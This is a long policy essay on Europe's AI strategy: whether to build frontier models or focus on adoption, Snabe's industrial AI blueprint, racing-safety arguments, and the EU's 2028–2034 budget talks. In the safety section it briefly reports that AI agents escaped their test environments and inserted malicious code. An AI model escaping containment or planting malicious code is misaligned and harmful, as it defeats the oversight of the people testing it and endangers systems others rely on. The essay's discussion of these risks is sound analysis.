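Many economists would say that Europe and the United States should specialise. Suppose advanced lithography and advanced AI chips each cost €50 billion to develop. If each ally develops one and buys the other, they spend €100 billion in total. If both develop both, they spend €200 billion, and each probably ends up with one inferior product. Specialising also gives each side a reason to treat the other well.

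Real estimates for Europe are larger. The Commission estimated that more autonomy in cloud services, AI and chips would cost €320 billion over ten years, according to Agence Europe, and von der Leyen spoke in Dublin of at least €500 billion for her wider aims. Money alone may not be enough. AI Frontiers notes that Meta is investing $125 billion this year, more than Germany's defence budget, and still trails OpenAI and Anthropic.

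People who doubt that mutual dependence protects Europe usually point out that the June order spared no ally, not even Britain. Mutual dependence is only reassuring if each side can hurt the other about as badly and as quickly, which is not true of lithography machines and cloud services. But the same episode also gives some support to the case for mutual dependence. On 19 June, AI Frontiers expected the controls to end soon, partly because they also locked out the foreign researchers on whom Anthropic's work depends. The controls ended 11 days later. It is unclear whether this was why, but American AI does seem to need foreigners more than the order implied.

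Europe can seek different degrees of sovereignty for different uses. The Commission's proposed Cloud and AI Development Act would create four levels of sovereignty for public bodies, with stricter requirements for more sensitive uses. For the most sensitive uses, a fallback may be enough. Suppose a power-grid operator would lose €40 million if its American AI service were cut off, but could prevent the loss by keeping an open-weight model ready on its own machines for €2 million a year. The fallback is worth buying if the chance of a cut-off is above 5 percent a year. A marketing agency that would lose €20,000 can wait for the service to come back.

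## Whether Europe must build frontier models or can gain by using AI

An open-weight model kept as a fallback protects a grid operator only if someone has built a good one. Europeans disagree about whether to build the most capable models themselves or focus mainly on using models that others build.

In her State of the Union address on 16 September 2026, von der Leyen argued that Europe can get the most value from frontier technology without building it. "We do not need to be the ones who develop the frontier technology," she told the European Parliament. According to Soares and Jahangir, she thought European companies could excel at AI for factories, hospitals, agriculture and autonomous driving. She hasn't given up on building models, since in Dublin she said that Europe invests too little in the most advanced ones, among other things. Her argument leaves open whether Europe would benefit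 from trying to lead at the frontier.

Companies that build models objected. Guancha's *冯德莱恩想放弃追赶中美，欧盟企业不干了* (2026), a Chinese retelling of a Politico report, describes an essay by Mistral's Arthur Mensch, roughly titled "build or surrender". Mensch argued that if Europe only builds applications on foreign models, it will get the leftovers and a serious trade imbalance. Jarek Kutylowski, the chief executive of DeepL, wanted Europe to control the whole chain from model to product. Max Junestrand, head of the Swedish legal-software company Legora, thought that trying to set up a competitive frontier laboratory now was very unrealistic, and wanted public and private money to go into creating value with the technology. All three recommended what suits their own business, since Mistral and DeepL make models and Legora builds on other companies' models.

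The letter is closer to von der Leyen's position than this quarrel suggests. Its signatories want simpler rules, more capital and published targets for adoption, all of which she could accept. They differ from her mainly in treating Europe's lag in development as a harm in itself, and in complaining that Europe regulates what others invent. They also differ among themselves. DeepL's chief executive signed, but so did Philippe Aghion, who favours specialised AI, and the head of Lovable, which grew quickly by building on foreign models. All of them can support reserving money for AI, but they would probably disagree about how to divide it.

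### The Snabe blueprint

*Europe's Industrial AI Opportunity – A Human-Centric Blueprint* is the most detailed official plan for adopting AI. Jim Hagemann Snabe, the EU's special envoy for industrial AI, gave it to von der Leyen on 30 November 2026. Industrial AI means AI used in manufacturing, transport, health care and similar sectors.

Snabe is Danish and chairs the supervisory board of Siemens, which sells factory automation and would gain from a strategy built on industrial AI. He is an unpaid adviser until 31 March 2027. The European Commission's *Commission appoints Jim Hagemann Snabe as Special Envoy for Industrial Artificial Intelligence* reports that a check before his appointment found no conflict of interest, and that he would suspend his seats on Google Cloud's advisory board and the board of C3.ai, an American AI software company.

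Snabe was supposed to deliver a traditional report in March 2027. According to B.T., he said AI was developing too fast to wait, so he delivered a blueprint with recommendations instead. In September, the European Commission's *State of the Union 2026* (2026) had already promised "game changing initiatives" for industrial AI in November. Snabe chose robotics and five sectors that it had named: health, transport, agriculture and food, advanced manufacturing, and defence and space.

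Snabe considers Europe "far behind" the United States and China in developing AI, but thinks it can still benefit greatly from using the technology. He proposes ten initiatives, each with a goal for 2030 and steps for the next 12 months. They include AI for preventive health care, precision agriculture (giving each patch of a field the treatment it needs) and responsible defence systems, according to EUbusiness' *Europe must seize opportunity of AI to drive growth* (2026). Von der Leyen said AI robots already weed fields in France and German doctors use AI to tailor kidney cancer treatment to each patient.

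Snabe wants Europe to do more than buy and use AI. Besides the 15 percent target for computing capacity, he proposes a European chip design house, which would design chips and pay another company to manufacture them, as Nvidia does. A successful one would make Europe less dependent on Nvidia, but probably no less dependent on the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. Building one would also take years. SiPearl, a French company founded in 2019 to design a European processor for supercomputers, didn't send its first design for manufacture until 2025.

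Snabe also recommends European language models and industrial models, for research and cybersecurity. A second-best model can be a real handicap in both fields, so this recommendation brings him closer to Mensch's position. A language model for cybersecurity that trails the attackers' models by a year would offer little defence, so Snabe would need something near the frontier in at least one field.

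To speed everything up, he asks for simpler rules, more data sharing, certification of AI models and targeted financing. Certification could help the hospital-software company in Lisbon if one recognised test replaced separate checks by each hospital. HuffPost Greece's *Στη φον ντερ Λάιεν η έκθεση* (2026) reports that the proposals also cover taxation, the welfare state and retraining workers.

### What the 12 to 18 months rest on

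The blueprint became known mostly for its deadline. Snabe writes that Europe has about 12 to 18 months to create momentum and direction, so that it can be among the leaders in the responsible development and use of industrial AI. Euronews' headline, *Europe has 12-18 months to catch up with US and China* (2026), presented this as a deadline for catching up, which is much harder. ifeng's *欧盟工业AI蓝图* (2026) reports that people on X then compared Europe to a man in a pub who boasts that he can knock out a grizzly bear. Commentator Pieter Cleppe more usefully objected that AI needs cheap and plentiful energy.

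Snabe introduces the deadline with "we estimate", presenting it as his team's own assessment, and B.T. reports no calculation behind it. A real deadline would depend on an event that made later action much more expensive or much less effective, such as competitors signing long contracts with most European manufacturers. Without such an event, it is hard to see why month 19 would be too late. In September, Aghion and Vestager's group gave Europe one year. The two groups of experts roughly agree, but they were responding to the same news and had proposed the same target for computing capacity.

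The deadline is also too early for the plans. Counted from 30 November 2026, it falls between the end of November 2027 and the end of May 2028. The last gigafactories will probably open around the end of 2028, and a new design house would be unlikely to have a chip by then. Europe can, however, commit money, change rules and get more firms to use AI within 18 months. The deadline makes sense for those decisions and may have been meant only for them.

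The blueprint is not binding. The News International's *EU unveils ‘industrial AI blueprint’ to lead global race* (2026) describes it as an agenda-setting roadmap, and ifeng notes that it is the envoy's personal advice rather than the EU's official position. The public can comment until 22 January 2027, and the Commission plans to assess progress in March, the report's original date.

### The adoption argument

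The argument that Europe can do well without leading at the frontier has four premises:

1. Models are becoming interchangeable, so it matters little who makes them.
2. Most of the gains from AI go to its users.
3. Europe has the industrial data and the companies to use AI well.
4. Europeans will keep their access to good models.

Ecosia changed supplier twice within a year, which is good evidence for the first premise. Stanford HAI's finding that the best American model was only 2.7 percent ahead of the best Chinese one in March also supports it. But small differences in quality can matter a great deal when AI works through long tasks on its own. Suppose a task has 20 steps and a single mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 99 percent of the time will finish 82 percent of such tasks, while one that is right 95 percent of the time will finish only 36 percent.

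Models are therefore interchangeable for some purposes and not for others. A company that uses a model to sort invoices gains little from a better one once the sorting is nearly perfect. A drug company competing with American rivals, or a bank defending itself against hackers, wants the best model available because the other side may have it.

The second premise has good historical support. In *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), the economist William Nordhaus estimated that innovators in the United States kept only about 2 percent of the value of their innovations between 1948 and 2001. Most of the rest went to consumers, largely because competition pushed prices down. The same may happen with AI as long as several developers sell similar models. A developer whose models were far better than the others could keep much more of the value.

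Kutylowski objects that companies now spend on AI models some of what they used to spend on software engineers, so money that went to European workers goes to the United States. He is right that the money leaves Europe, but whether the engineers find other work matters more. Suppose a European company replaces €2 million of engineers' work a year with a foreign model that costs €500,000 a year. The company saves €1.5 million. Europe as a whole gains the same amount if the engineers find equally productive jobs, but loses €500,000 if they find no work. Buying a European model at the same price would improve either result by at most €500,000, while getting the engineers back into equally productive jobs would add €2 million.

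Mensch's objection about the trade imbalance is weaker, because a deficit in one product is not a good reason to worry about importing it. Europe also imports most of its oil and gas, and pays for them by exporting other things. Dependence on a few sellers can be a good reason to worry.

### How much Europeans use AI, and what they gain

The adoption argument holds only if Europeans adopt AI. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, found that 13.5 percent of firms with at least ten employees used it in 2024 and 20 percent in 2025. Von der Leyen's figure of 37 percent is almost twice the 2025 figure. It matches a 2025 survey by the European Investment Bank, which gives larger firms more weight. The survey found almost the same share in the United States, but American firms used AI for more kinds of work.

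| Use of AI in 2025 | EU | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms, official surveys | 20% | about 18% | no comparable survey |
| People using generative AI | 33% | 55% | 37% |

These figures are not directly comparable. The US Census Bureau asks about the previous two weeks and includes firms with fewer than ten employees, which use AI less, so its figure would be higher on Eurostat's definition. The figures for individuals cover ages 16 to 74 in Europe (Eurostat), ages 18 to 64 in the United States (a survey by Bick, Blandin and Deming) and the whole population in China (China Internet Network Information Center). Leaving out older people raises the American figure, while including children and the very old lowers the Chinese one. European firms seem to use AI slightly less than American firms, and the gap seems to be wider among individuals. Both gaps are much smaller than those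 in investment and computing capacity.

AI adoption differs greatly within Europe. In 2025, 42 percent of Danish firms used AI, compared with about 5 percent of Romanian firms. Both countries have access to the same foreign models, so the difference must come from other factors, such as skills, company size and management. This supports the case for focusing on adoption, because a European frontier model would not remove these obstacles in Romania.

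The Commission wants 75 percent of businesses to use AI by 2030, according to SpaceDaily. The share was 20 percent in 2025 and would have to rise by 11 percentage points a year, compared with 6.5 from 2024 to 2025. The target in EU law is easier to meet, because companies that use cloud computing or big data also count. In October 2025 the Commission put €1 billion towards promoting AI in sectors such as pharmaceuticals, energy and defence, most of it from the existing research programme. That is small next to the €30 billion planned for gigafactories, so EU spending doesn't yet match von der Leyen's argument.

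The best European evidence on productivity comes from Aldasoro and colleagues' *AI adoption, productivity and employment* (2026). It uses data on more than 12,000 firms and compares European firms with similar American ones to separate the effect of AI from the tendency of better firms to adopt it earlier. AI raised labour productivity by about 4 percent, with no sign of job losses in the short run. Medium-sized and large firms got most of the benefit, and firms gained more if they also invested in training, software and data.

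Studies of single tasks find larger effects. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) followed about 5,000 customer-support workers and found that an AI assistant let them solve 15 percent more problems an hour, with the least experienced gaining most. But *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) found that chatbots saved users among 25,000 Danish workers only about 3 percent of their time, with no measurable effect on pay or hours. The results are compatible. If AI makes people 15 percent faster at tasks that fill a fifth of their week, it saves a little under 3 percent of their working time.

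All three studies cover much weaker AI than companies can buy today, so the gains should be larger now. If firms that produce another fifth of the EU's output adopted AI and gained even the earlier estimate of 4 percent, EU output would rise by 0.8 percent, or roughly €145 billion a year. That annual gain is almost five times the size of the entire gigafactory plan. Late adopters may gain less than early ones, but adoption would still be worth the money unless the estimate is far too high.

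### Europe's industrial data

Von der Leyen's third premise, the one she repeats most often, is that Europe could benefit greatly from AI by using the data of its strong manufacturing industry. She said this on her way into the Dublin meeting, according to B.T.'s *Von der Leyen vil bruge industridata til at få Europa frem* (2026). Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, made a similar case a year earlier, saying in *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen on the Apply AI Strategy* that European companies lead the world market in industrial automation.

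Europe's industrial data is a strength because it isn't on the internet. A developer in California can copy billions of web pages but not 20 years of vibration measurements from German turbines. An AI model trained on those measurements can warn an operator that a bearing will fail, which a general chatbot can't do from text alone.

This data is hard to pool because it belongs to thousands of companies, many of them competitors, which store it in different formats and worry about trade secrets. Since September 2025, the EU's Data Act has let users of connected machines get the data those machines produce, but it doesn't require anyone to pool it. Snabe's request for more data sharing suggests that much of the advantage is still only potential. European manufacturers can also take their data to foreign partners. Siemens, for instance, develops industrial AI with Microsoft and Nvidia.

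China is an even bigger problem for this premise. It installed 354,000 industrial robots in 2025, about 59 percent of the world total, according to ifeng. All of Europe installed about 85,000 in 2024. Siemens' industrial AI agent, Eigen, is spreading fastest in China. Robots in use produce data and experience, so China's lead could grow. Europe may well be ahead of the United States in industrial AI, but it would still face strong competition if it shifted its focus from chatbots to factories.

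The fourth premise, continued access, has been the weakest since the American order of June. It doesn't fail completely, because access returned after 18 days and fallback models can cover many uses. But European governments can no longer take access for granted.

### The frontier argument

People who want Europe to build frontier models also rely on four premises: the best models give their makers advantages that others can't buy, a region that doesn't build models loses the knowledge it needs to use them well, foreign supply is unreliable, and Europe could reach the frontier at an acceptable price.

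Self-improvement is the best reason to accept the first premise. Suppose a laboratory uses its newest model to help design the next one, and sells the newest model only six months later. Its customers are always at least six months behind, and its lead may grow because each model speeds up the development of the next. Europe could never catch up by buying access. Von der Leyen warned in September that self-improving models pose growing dangers, so she can't easily dismiss the possibility as far-fetched when she talks about competition.

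The evidence so far is mixed. Chinese developers stayed close behind American ones through March 2026 with much less computing capacity, which would be unexpected if the leaders were increasing their lead. But that comparison covers only publicly available models, and a growing lead would show up first inside the laboratories.

Nicole Lemke of the think tank interface told Soares and Jahangir that expertise at the frontier builds up across capabilities, talent and the ability to evaluate AI systems. She concluded that Europe doesn't need to win the race to scale up but does need enough technical depth to keep its advantages in applied AI. That seems right, and it is a good reason to have some capable developers, though they may not need to be at the very front. Lovable, a European company, has succeeded using models it didn't make.

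There is also historical evidence that countries can gain by using technologies they didn't lead in inventing. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist, argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that the United States overtook Britain in the late 19th century because it spread new machinery through its whole economy, not because it dominated the leading inventions. Aghion's point that the United States later pulled ahead of Europe by adopting computers more fully is consistent with this. But the United States also made many of those computers, so it's unclear from that example whether making or using them mattered more.

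The premise about cost is the hardest to defend. Meta's spending of $125 billion this year has not put it in the lead, and Mistral raised only €3 billion in its latest funding round. Europe would also have to keep spending every year to stay at the frontier.

Training a model that is a year behind the best ones costs much less than training a leading model. In 2024, Epoch AI estimated that the computing needed to train a language model to a given level of performance halved about every eight months. At that rate, a European developer could match today's €1 billion training run a year later for about €350 million, before counting salaries and failed experiments. Its product would not be the best available, but it would give customers a decent alternative if foreign suppliers raised prices or disappeared.

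*A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe* (2026), by Aghion, Vestager and other contributors, is the fullest recent strategy for building European strength at the frontier, but it doesn't settle the dispute. It leaves how to support adoption outside its scope, along with military AI and the distribution of gains, though the contributors consider these questions important and urgent. A government with €10 billion to spend has to compare what the money would achieve in computing capacity with what it would achieve in training and software for ordinary firms.

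Neglecting frontier development would be harder for Europe to correct than spending too much on it. If Europe neglects it and later needs it, it will have to find experienced teams and computing capacity when everyone else wants them too. If it spends heavily and fails, it will have lost the money and perhaps some years of faster adoption. This difference justifies keeping some ability to build good models even if von der Leyen is probably right, but it doesn't justify matching American spending.

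### Specialised, adapted and joint models

Specialised models are the easiest compromise to defend when their data is private. The Centre for Future Generations has warned that general models are overtaking specialised ones. Translation is an obvious example, because the internet is full of translated text. General models are much less likely to soon overtake models trained on turbine vibrations or a chemical plant's records. Europe's specialised developers should therefore worry less about how narrow their field is than about whether an American developer can get the same data.

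Adapting an open-weight model costs even less, because the original developer has already paid for the expensive initial training. A group of hospitals could download one, train it further on its own reports, and run it on its own machines without sending patient data to anyone. The hospitals would still have to test the result carefully, since extra training can make a model worse at things it used to do well. They would also depend on developers continuing to publish good models. Most of the best open-weight models are Chinese. If China's developers stopped publishing, a good enough European open-weight model would limit the damage, which is an argument for supporting Mistral even though Large 4 isn't the best.

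Guancha reports that a European consortium led by the Italian company Domyn is already training a frontier model that will be open to all of Europe and support every official EU language. Mistral's Large 4 already supports those languages, and its weights are public. The consortium therefore needs to show what its model will add, such as better performance in Maltese, more openness about the training data or much greater capability.

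The seven countries behind EFAI have their own laboratory, and Tusk wants both an "EMBL for AI" and an "Airbus for AI". Some of these projects could complement each other. But if each hires its own engineers and prepares its own data, Europe will have replaced 35 small national projects with four or five larger ones that still can't compete. A "CERN for AI" would make sense only if governments gave it money and computing time that they would otherwise spend separately.

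In *Europe in the Age of AI*, the Tony Blair Institute, a British think tank, argues that Europe should treat digital sovereignty as leverage rather than self-sufficiency, and should act as a wider group that includes Britain, Norway, Switzerland and Ukraine. Including Britain would add one of the continent's largest groups of AI researchers. The institute also wants Europe to match its global peers on AI investment, which raises the problem of cost again.

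### Would another competitor make AI less safe?

Some people oppose a European frontier effort because it could make AI more dangerous. Developers who fear losing a race may test their models less, and another serious competitor gives them one more reason to hurry.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) put this argument into a simple mathematical model in *Racing to the Precipice*. Each team has a level of skill and chooses a level of safety, and its speed is its skill minus its safety. The fastest team wins, and the less safety it chose, the more likely a disaster is. They found that extra teams can increase the danger, especially when taking risks matters more than skill.

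Suppose the leader has a skill of 0.8 and its only rival has 0.6 and takes no precautions. The leader can choose a safety level of almost 0.2 and still win. If a European team enters with a skill of 0.3, the leader can still choose almost 0.2, because the new team is too far behind to threaten it. If the European team enters with 0.75 and also takes no precautions, the leader must keep its safety level below 0.05 to win. The safety objection is therefore weak against Europe's present developers, but much stronger against a plan that succeeds in bringing them close to the leader.

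The example assumes that the European team is reckless. A careful team could help by developing safety methods that others copy, as the Centre for Future Generations hopes its central hub would. But a careful team also loses in this model, which creates the pressure that worries critics. Publishing the weights adds another risk, since a developer can't recall a dangerous AI model once people have downloaded it.

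Von der Leyen wants the leading laboratories to slow down. In September, after AI agents had escaped their test environments and inserted malicious code, she called on Europe to "pace the frontier" and planned to invite the laboratories to discuss how. She said the heads of the most advanced companies were also calling for a slowdown on self-improving models. This fits her view that Europe needn't lead, since it is awkward to ask others to slow down while trying to overtake them. Cori Crider of the Future of Tech Institute disliked hearing the language of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, copied almost wholesale. Crider had some reason to be suspicious, because a slowdown that applied equally to everyone would keep today's leaders ahead.

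Advocates of building frontier models reply that a region without frontier developers has little say over how those developers behave. Europe has some influence through its market. The AI Act lets the Commission demand information from American developers, and the Commission has questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. Britain's AI Security Institute has tested American models before their release, although the leading British laboratory belongs to Google. So a government can gain expertise and some access to models without a domestically owned frontier developer.

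This kind of influence has limits. Britain's expertise didn't get it an exemption in June. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute told Soares and Jahangir that Brussels still lacks clear red lines and independent evaluation of the most powerful systems. He also sees no credible answer to what Europe would do if nobody could show that a system remains under meaningful human control. A European frontier laboratory would help with evaluation because its staff would know how such systems work. But it wouldn't decide where the red lines should be, and it would have a commercial interest in making them lenient. Hiring more than 36 people for the AI Office's evaluation unit would improve evaluation sooner and for far less money.

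### The scientists' letter of November 2025

Both sides use the speed of AI progress to argue for acting now, and some scientists have questioned the source of that urgency. In May 2025, von der Leyen said that when the EU negotiated its current budget, people expected AI to approach human reasoning around 2050, but that she now expected it in 2026. In November 2025, 73 scientists asked her to retract the claim. They complained that the Commission had relied on statements by the heads of companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Nvidia, which make money when governments and investors believe those statements.

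The scientists were right about the quality of the evidence. A chief executive who is raising billions of euros has an interest in predicting rapid progress, and the Commission should have looked for independent measurements before repeating the forecast.

The forecast has held up much better than they expected. In 2026, AI solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics, including the Riemann hypothesis in November, and AI agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. The phrase "approach human reasoning" is too vague to test exactly, and the same models still make mistakes that a careful person wouldn't. But anyone whose plans in 2025 assumed that the companies were merely advertising would have been badly prepared for 2026.

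Europe can now justify some urgency by pointing to what the models do, without relying on company forecasts. This supports Snabe's decision not to wait until March, but not the number of months he gave. It doesn't settle whether Europe should build frontier models or focus on using AI. Faster progress makes falling behind at the frontier more serious, but it also increases what European factories and hospitals lose each year they don't use AI.

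## What the EU's 2028–2034 budget can change

The signatories' most urgent demand is that the EU reserve money for AI in its next long-term budget. They reason that large-scale public money would attract a larger amount of private money, and that whatever this budget leaves out will not exist before 2035. EU leaders had not agreed on the budget by early December 2026, and the latest draft allocates less to competitiveness than the Commission proposed.

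### How the EU makes a seven-year budget

The long-term budget caps what the EU may commit to each broad area of spending each year. Every national government must agree to it, and national leaders normally settle the main figures before ministers vote. Parliament must also consent. It can only accept or reject the whole package, but it can win changes by threatening to reject it.

Governments and Parliament also pass a separate law for each programme, stating what the money is for. Most of these laws need only a qualified majority of governments (at least 55 percent of member states that together have at least 65 percent of the EU's population). A reserved sum for AI would probably go into the laws on the European Competitiveness Fund and the research programme, so a single government couldn't veto it directly, though it could delay agreement on the ceilings. Each year, ministers and Parliament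 agree on a budget within those ceilings.

In July 2025, the Commission proposed a budget of about €2 trillion, compared with €1.21 trillion for 2021 to 2027, according to Kroet in *Commission nearly doubles research, innovation fund in long-term budget*.

### Where the talks stand

Leaders discussed the budget in October without result, as Euronews' *Inconclusive sparring at EU summit puts budget timeline into question* (2026) reported on the 15th, the date on the letter. On 21 November Costa presented the compromise announced in the European Council's *Multiannual Financial Framework* (2026). The compromise is €204 billion, or 10 percent, smaller than the Commission's plan, according to The Brussels Times' *Costa proposes EU funding shifts with spending hikes and revenue reforms* (2026). It would still raise spending on competitiveness by 120 percent and on defence by 232 percent compared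 with the current budget. Costa also wants five new sources of revenue, including one based on large companies' digital services. With these, national contributions would rise only from 0.80 to 0.82 percent of national income on average.

Parliament's negotiators rejected the total as too low. The Brussels Times' *EU Parliament clashes with Council over budget cuts in long-term plan* (2026) reports that the total equals 0.97 percent of the EU's national income, excluding the cost of the EU's pandemic borrowing, compared with the 1.11 percent agreed in 2020. The budget can grow by hundreds of billions of euros and still shrink as a share of income, because prices and incomes have risen since 2020. The 0.14-point difference equals about €25 billion a year at the economy's current size.

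The European Council (2026) set aside 26 and 27 November for the budget, financing for Ukraine and the leadership of the European Central Bank. Shortly after midnight on the first night, Euronews' *EU summit ends in disarray as leaders cling to red lines* (2026) reported that the talks had turned bitter and that Costa had failed to change the leaders' positions. They remained far from a deal, as the Irish Times' *EU leaders ‘light years away’ from landing deal* (2026) reported. Europa Press' *Los líderes de la UE retomarán en diciembre la negociación del presupuesto* (2026) reported that leaders will try again on 17 and 18 December, but a deal by the end of the year is in serious doubt, according to Euronews' *What now for the EU budget after a chaotic, inconclusive summit?* (2026).

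The legal deadline is a year later, since the new budget starts in January 2028. In 2020 Parliament gave its consent only two weeks before the current budget began. If leaders miss the deadline, the 2027 ceilings continue. That would be worse for AI companies than for farmers, because existing policies would keep going but there would be little room for a new fund.

### What the drafts offer AI

The European Competitiveness Fund would combine 14 existing programmes, according to The Brussels Times' *MEPs back €30b budget increase* (2026). Its four parts cover digital technology, clean industry, health and the bio-economy, and defence and space. Some press reports put the Fund at about €410 billion and others at about €234 billion. The larger figure includes the research programme, according to Times Higher Education's *‘More transparency needed’ despite ‘promising’ Horizon budget* (2025).

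| Billions of euros over seven years | Commission, July 2025 | Parliament's industry committee, November 2026 | Costa, November 2026 (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole budget | about 2,000 | not its decision | about 1,800 |
| Competitiveness Fund without research | 234 | 264 | 182 to 210 |
| Research programme | 175 | not in this vote | about 147 |

The figures for Costa's draft are approximate because the sources may use different price levels. The research figure is the current €93.5 billion plus his 57 percent increase. Parliament's president, Roberta Metsola, told leaders that the Fund was now €52.5 billion below the Commission's proposal, according to The Brussels Times' *EU Parliament leader warns bloc risking cohesion with deep budget cuts* (2026). That is a 22 percent cut to the Fund if her figure excludes research, or a 13 percent cut to the Fund and research combined if it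 includes research. Both cuts are deeper than the 10 percent cut to the budget as a whole.

Metsola also said that €22 billion of this was a further cut. *Commission negotiating box adds EUR 45 billion in cuts* (2026), an automated news summary from AiSeek, puts the latest cuts to the whole budget at €45 billion. If the two figures are comparable, almost half of the cuts fell on the Fund, although it makes up at most a fifth of the Commission's plan. Costa had said in Dublin, eight days before he presented his draft, that the Fund would be decisive for AI. The Fund would still be much larger than the programmes it replaces, but leaders evidently find it easier to cut money that nobody receives yet.

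The Commission's proposal set aside €54.8 billion for the "digital transition", according to Kroet. That is €7.8 billion a year, and it has to cover other digital technologies as well as AI. DIGITALEUROPE responded that Europe needed an extra €157 billion to €227 billion of investment a year to close the gap with other regions. Most of that would have to be private money, but the comparison explains why the signatories want a much larger sum reserved for AI.

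### Reserved money or flexible money

A dedicated allocation would protect AI funding from competing priorities. Suppose the Fund has €50 billion for all digital technology and a chip factory gets into trouble in 2030. Officials could spend AI's share on the factory, but if lawmakers had reserved €20 billion for AI, doing so would require a change in the law. A reserved sum would also let companies plan, since a developer that expects public orders until 2034 can sign a longer lease on a data centre. And auditors could check whether the EU had spent the money on AI.

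The EU has already tried this on a small scale. In 2021 lawmakers reserved about €2.1 billion for AI within the Digital Europe programme. Two years later they passed the European Chips Act, which promotes chip production, and cut the AI allocation by about a fifth, to about €1.7 billion, to help fund it. A dedicated allocation is safer than unreserved funding, but lawmakers can still cut it to pay for a new priority.

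The same episode also supports keeping the budget flexible. When the EU designed its current budget, ChatGPT didn't exist and few people expected a worldwide shortage of chips. A detailed plan for AI spending written in 2026 could look just as dated by 2031. It might, for instance, pay for more data centres when the shortage was of electricity or of people who could use AI well. The Commission proposed merging so many programmes partly because applicants found the old ones complex and hard to navigate. Governments that pay more into the budget than they get back also tend to want new priorities to replace old ones, which is harder if every sector has a protected share.

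However, flexible money tends to go to whoever lobbies best at the time, and other sectors are already securing protection. Metsola pointed out that the EU's institutions had found a way to ring-fence some money for agriculture, and Parliament's industry committee wants a dedicated budget for critical raw materials and a separate section for energy infrastructure. If AI is left with whatever remains, its funding will be less flexible than the Commission intended and still unprotected.

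A sensible compromise would reserve a minimum for AI without fixing the split between compute, research and adoption, which lawmakers would review every two years. It would also have to define what counts as AI spending. Otherwise, a ministry could buy ordinary office software with a chatbot in it and report the whole purchase as AI spending.

The research programme's close link to the Fund, through joint work programmes and a single rulebook, "remains opaque", Kurt Deketelaere of the League of European Research Universities told Times Higher Education. The 54 want AI money reserved in both programmes, so someone would have to decide which one pays for a project such as a new flagship institution. Without a clear division, both might pay for similar work, or officials in each might expect the other programme to pay.

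### Does everything else have to wait until 2035?

The most direct way to add money later is to revise the long-term budget, which leaders last did in February 2024. They agreed on €50 billion for Ukraine, so large changes are possible mid-budget. The Commission had also asked for €10 billion for a new platform supporting strategic technologies, including AI, but leaders gave it €1.5 billion, all for defence, and took €2.1 billion from the research programme to help pay for the revision. Hungary was able to hold up the agreement for weeks because a revision, like the budget itself, needs unanimity.

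Reserves are quicker to use, and Parliament's industry committee wants a €10.11 billion "flexibility reserve" inside the Fund for unforeseen challenges. However, the latest draft of the wider budget cuts the margins and flexibility cushions by 42 percent, according to AiSeek. If leaders accept that cut, the signatories' warning will become more accurate.

Joint borrowing has provided far larger sums. In July 2020 leaders agreed that the EU would borrow up to €750 billion (in 2018 prices) for recovery from the pandemic. Governments had to devote at least 20 percent of their plans under the main part of the programme to digital projects. In 2025 the EU created another borrowing scheme, which lends governments up to €150 billion for defence. Ministers approved it by qualified majority, without Parliament's consent, less than three months after the Commission proposed it. They used a treaty article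 meant for exceptional situations.

Both precedents came from emergencies that frightened governments. Being overtaken in AI happens more slowly and is easier to ignore, although losing access to American models for a long time might change that. Borrowed money also has to be repaid, and the EU's repayments for the recovery programme will take up part of the next budget, which is one reason leaders are arguing over the rest. Loans would suit a data centre with paying customers better than basic research.

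National governments can fund AI without a new EU budget. Public spending in the EU is almost half of GDP, while the EU budget is about 1 percent of national income. France announced €109 billion of AI investment in February 2025, most of it private, and seven countries launched EFAI with the Commission in December 2026. But rich countries can do this much more easily than poor ones, and a Bulgarian start-up gains little from a French programme. Separate national plans could also duplicate work, as happened with the 35 language models.

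The European Investment Bank can also act between budgets because it borrows on the financial markets. Through its TechEU programme, it aims to mobilise €70 billion for European technology by 2027, according to *EU proposes €50bn Sovereign Tech Equity Fund for AI and quantum* (Stanciuc, 2026). But the bank has to protect its credit rating, so it can take more risk when the EU budget covers some of the losses.

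These precedents support only the weaker version of the 2035 claim. Large new sums arrive outside the normal budget in emergencies, but otherwise late requests for technology money mostly fail. The claim also distracts from a delay at the start of the budget period. The first projects may not receive money until well into 2028 or later, when Snabe's window of 12 to 18 months will have almost closed. If he is right about the urgency, what the EU and national governments can spend in 2027 matters most.

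### An example with four private euros for each public one

If the EU put €50 billion into AI over seven years and each public euro attracted four private ones, the total would be €250 billion, or about €36 billion a year.

Four American technology companies planned to invest $650 billion in data centres in 2026, about €590 billion at November's exchange rate. The European programme would invest 6 percent of that amount each year. To match the American companies at the same ratio, the EU would have to contribute €118 billion a year, or €826 billion over seven years, which is almost half of Costa's draft budget.

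But €36 billion a year would be a large sum for Europe, nearly twice the roughly €19 billion that its AI companies raised from private investors in 2025. It could pay for several large funding rounds and a lot of rented compute. It could change the prospects of European companies even if Europe's total remained small next to America's, so whether the sum is "visible from Washington and Beijing" is probably the wrong test.

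The reported multiple would be four in every row below, but the true one depends on how much of the private money would have come anyway:

| Share of the €200 billion that investors would have spent anyway | Extra private euros per public euro | Total extra investment | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | €250 billion | €36 billion |
| Half | 2 | €150 billion | €21 billion |
| Four-fifths | 0.8 | €90 billion | €13 billion |

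### What earlier programmes achieved

The best-known EU precedent is the European Fund for Strategic Investments, usually called the Juncker Plan, which began in 2015. It started with a €16 billion guarantee from the EU budget and €5 billion from the European Investment Bank, and aimed for €315 billion of investment, 15 times the initial €21 billion. Each initial euro was supposed to support about three euros of financing from the bank, and each euro of financing to support five euros of total investment.

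This multiple can't be compared with the one in the example, because a guarantee pays out only when a project loses money and so can cover far more investment than the same amount of cash. The total also included public money from other sources. In 2019 the European Court of Auditors, the EU's financial watchdog, concluded that the fund had helped to finance substantial additional investment but that the reported figures sometimes overstated it. Some operations replaced other financing from the bank or EU programmes, and some projects could have found money elsewhere.

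Parliament's industry committee wants to raise the maximum guarantee of InvestEU, the Juncker Plan's successor, to €150 billion from the €70 billion the Commission proposed. A larger guarantee could support a lot of lending for fairly little cash, but it would help a company that builds data centres more than a start-up without revenue, which needs investors who will share its losses.

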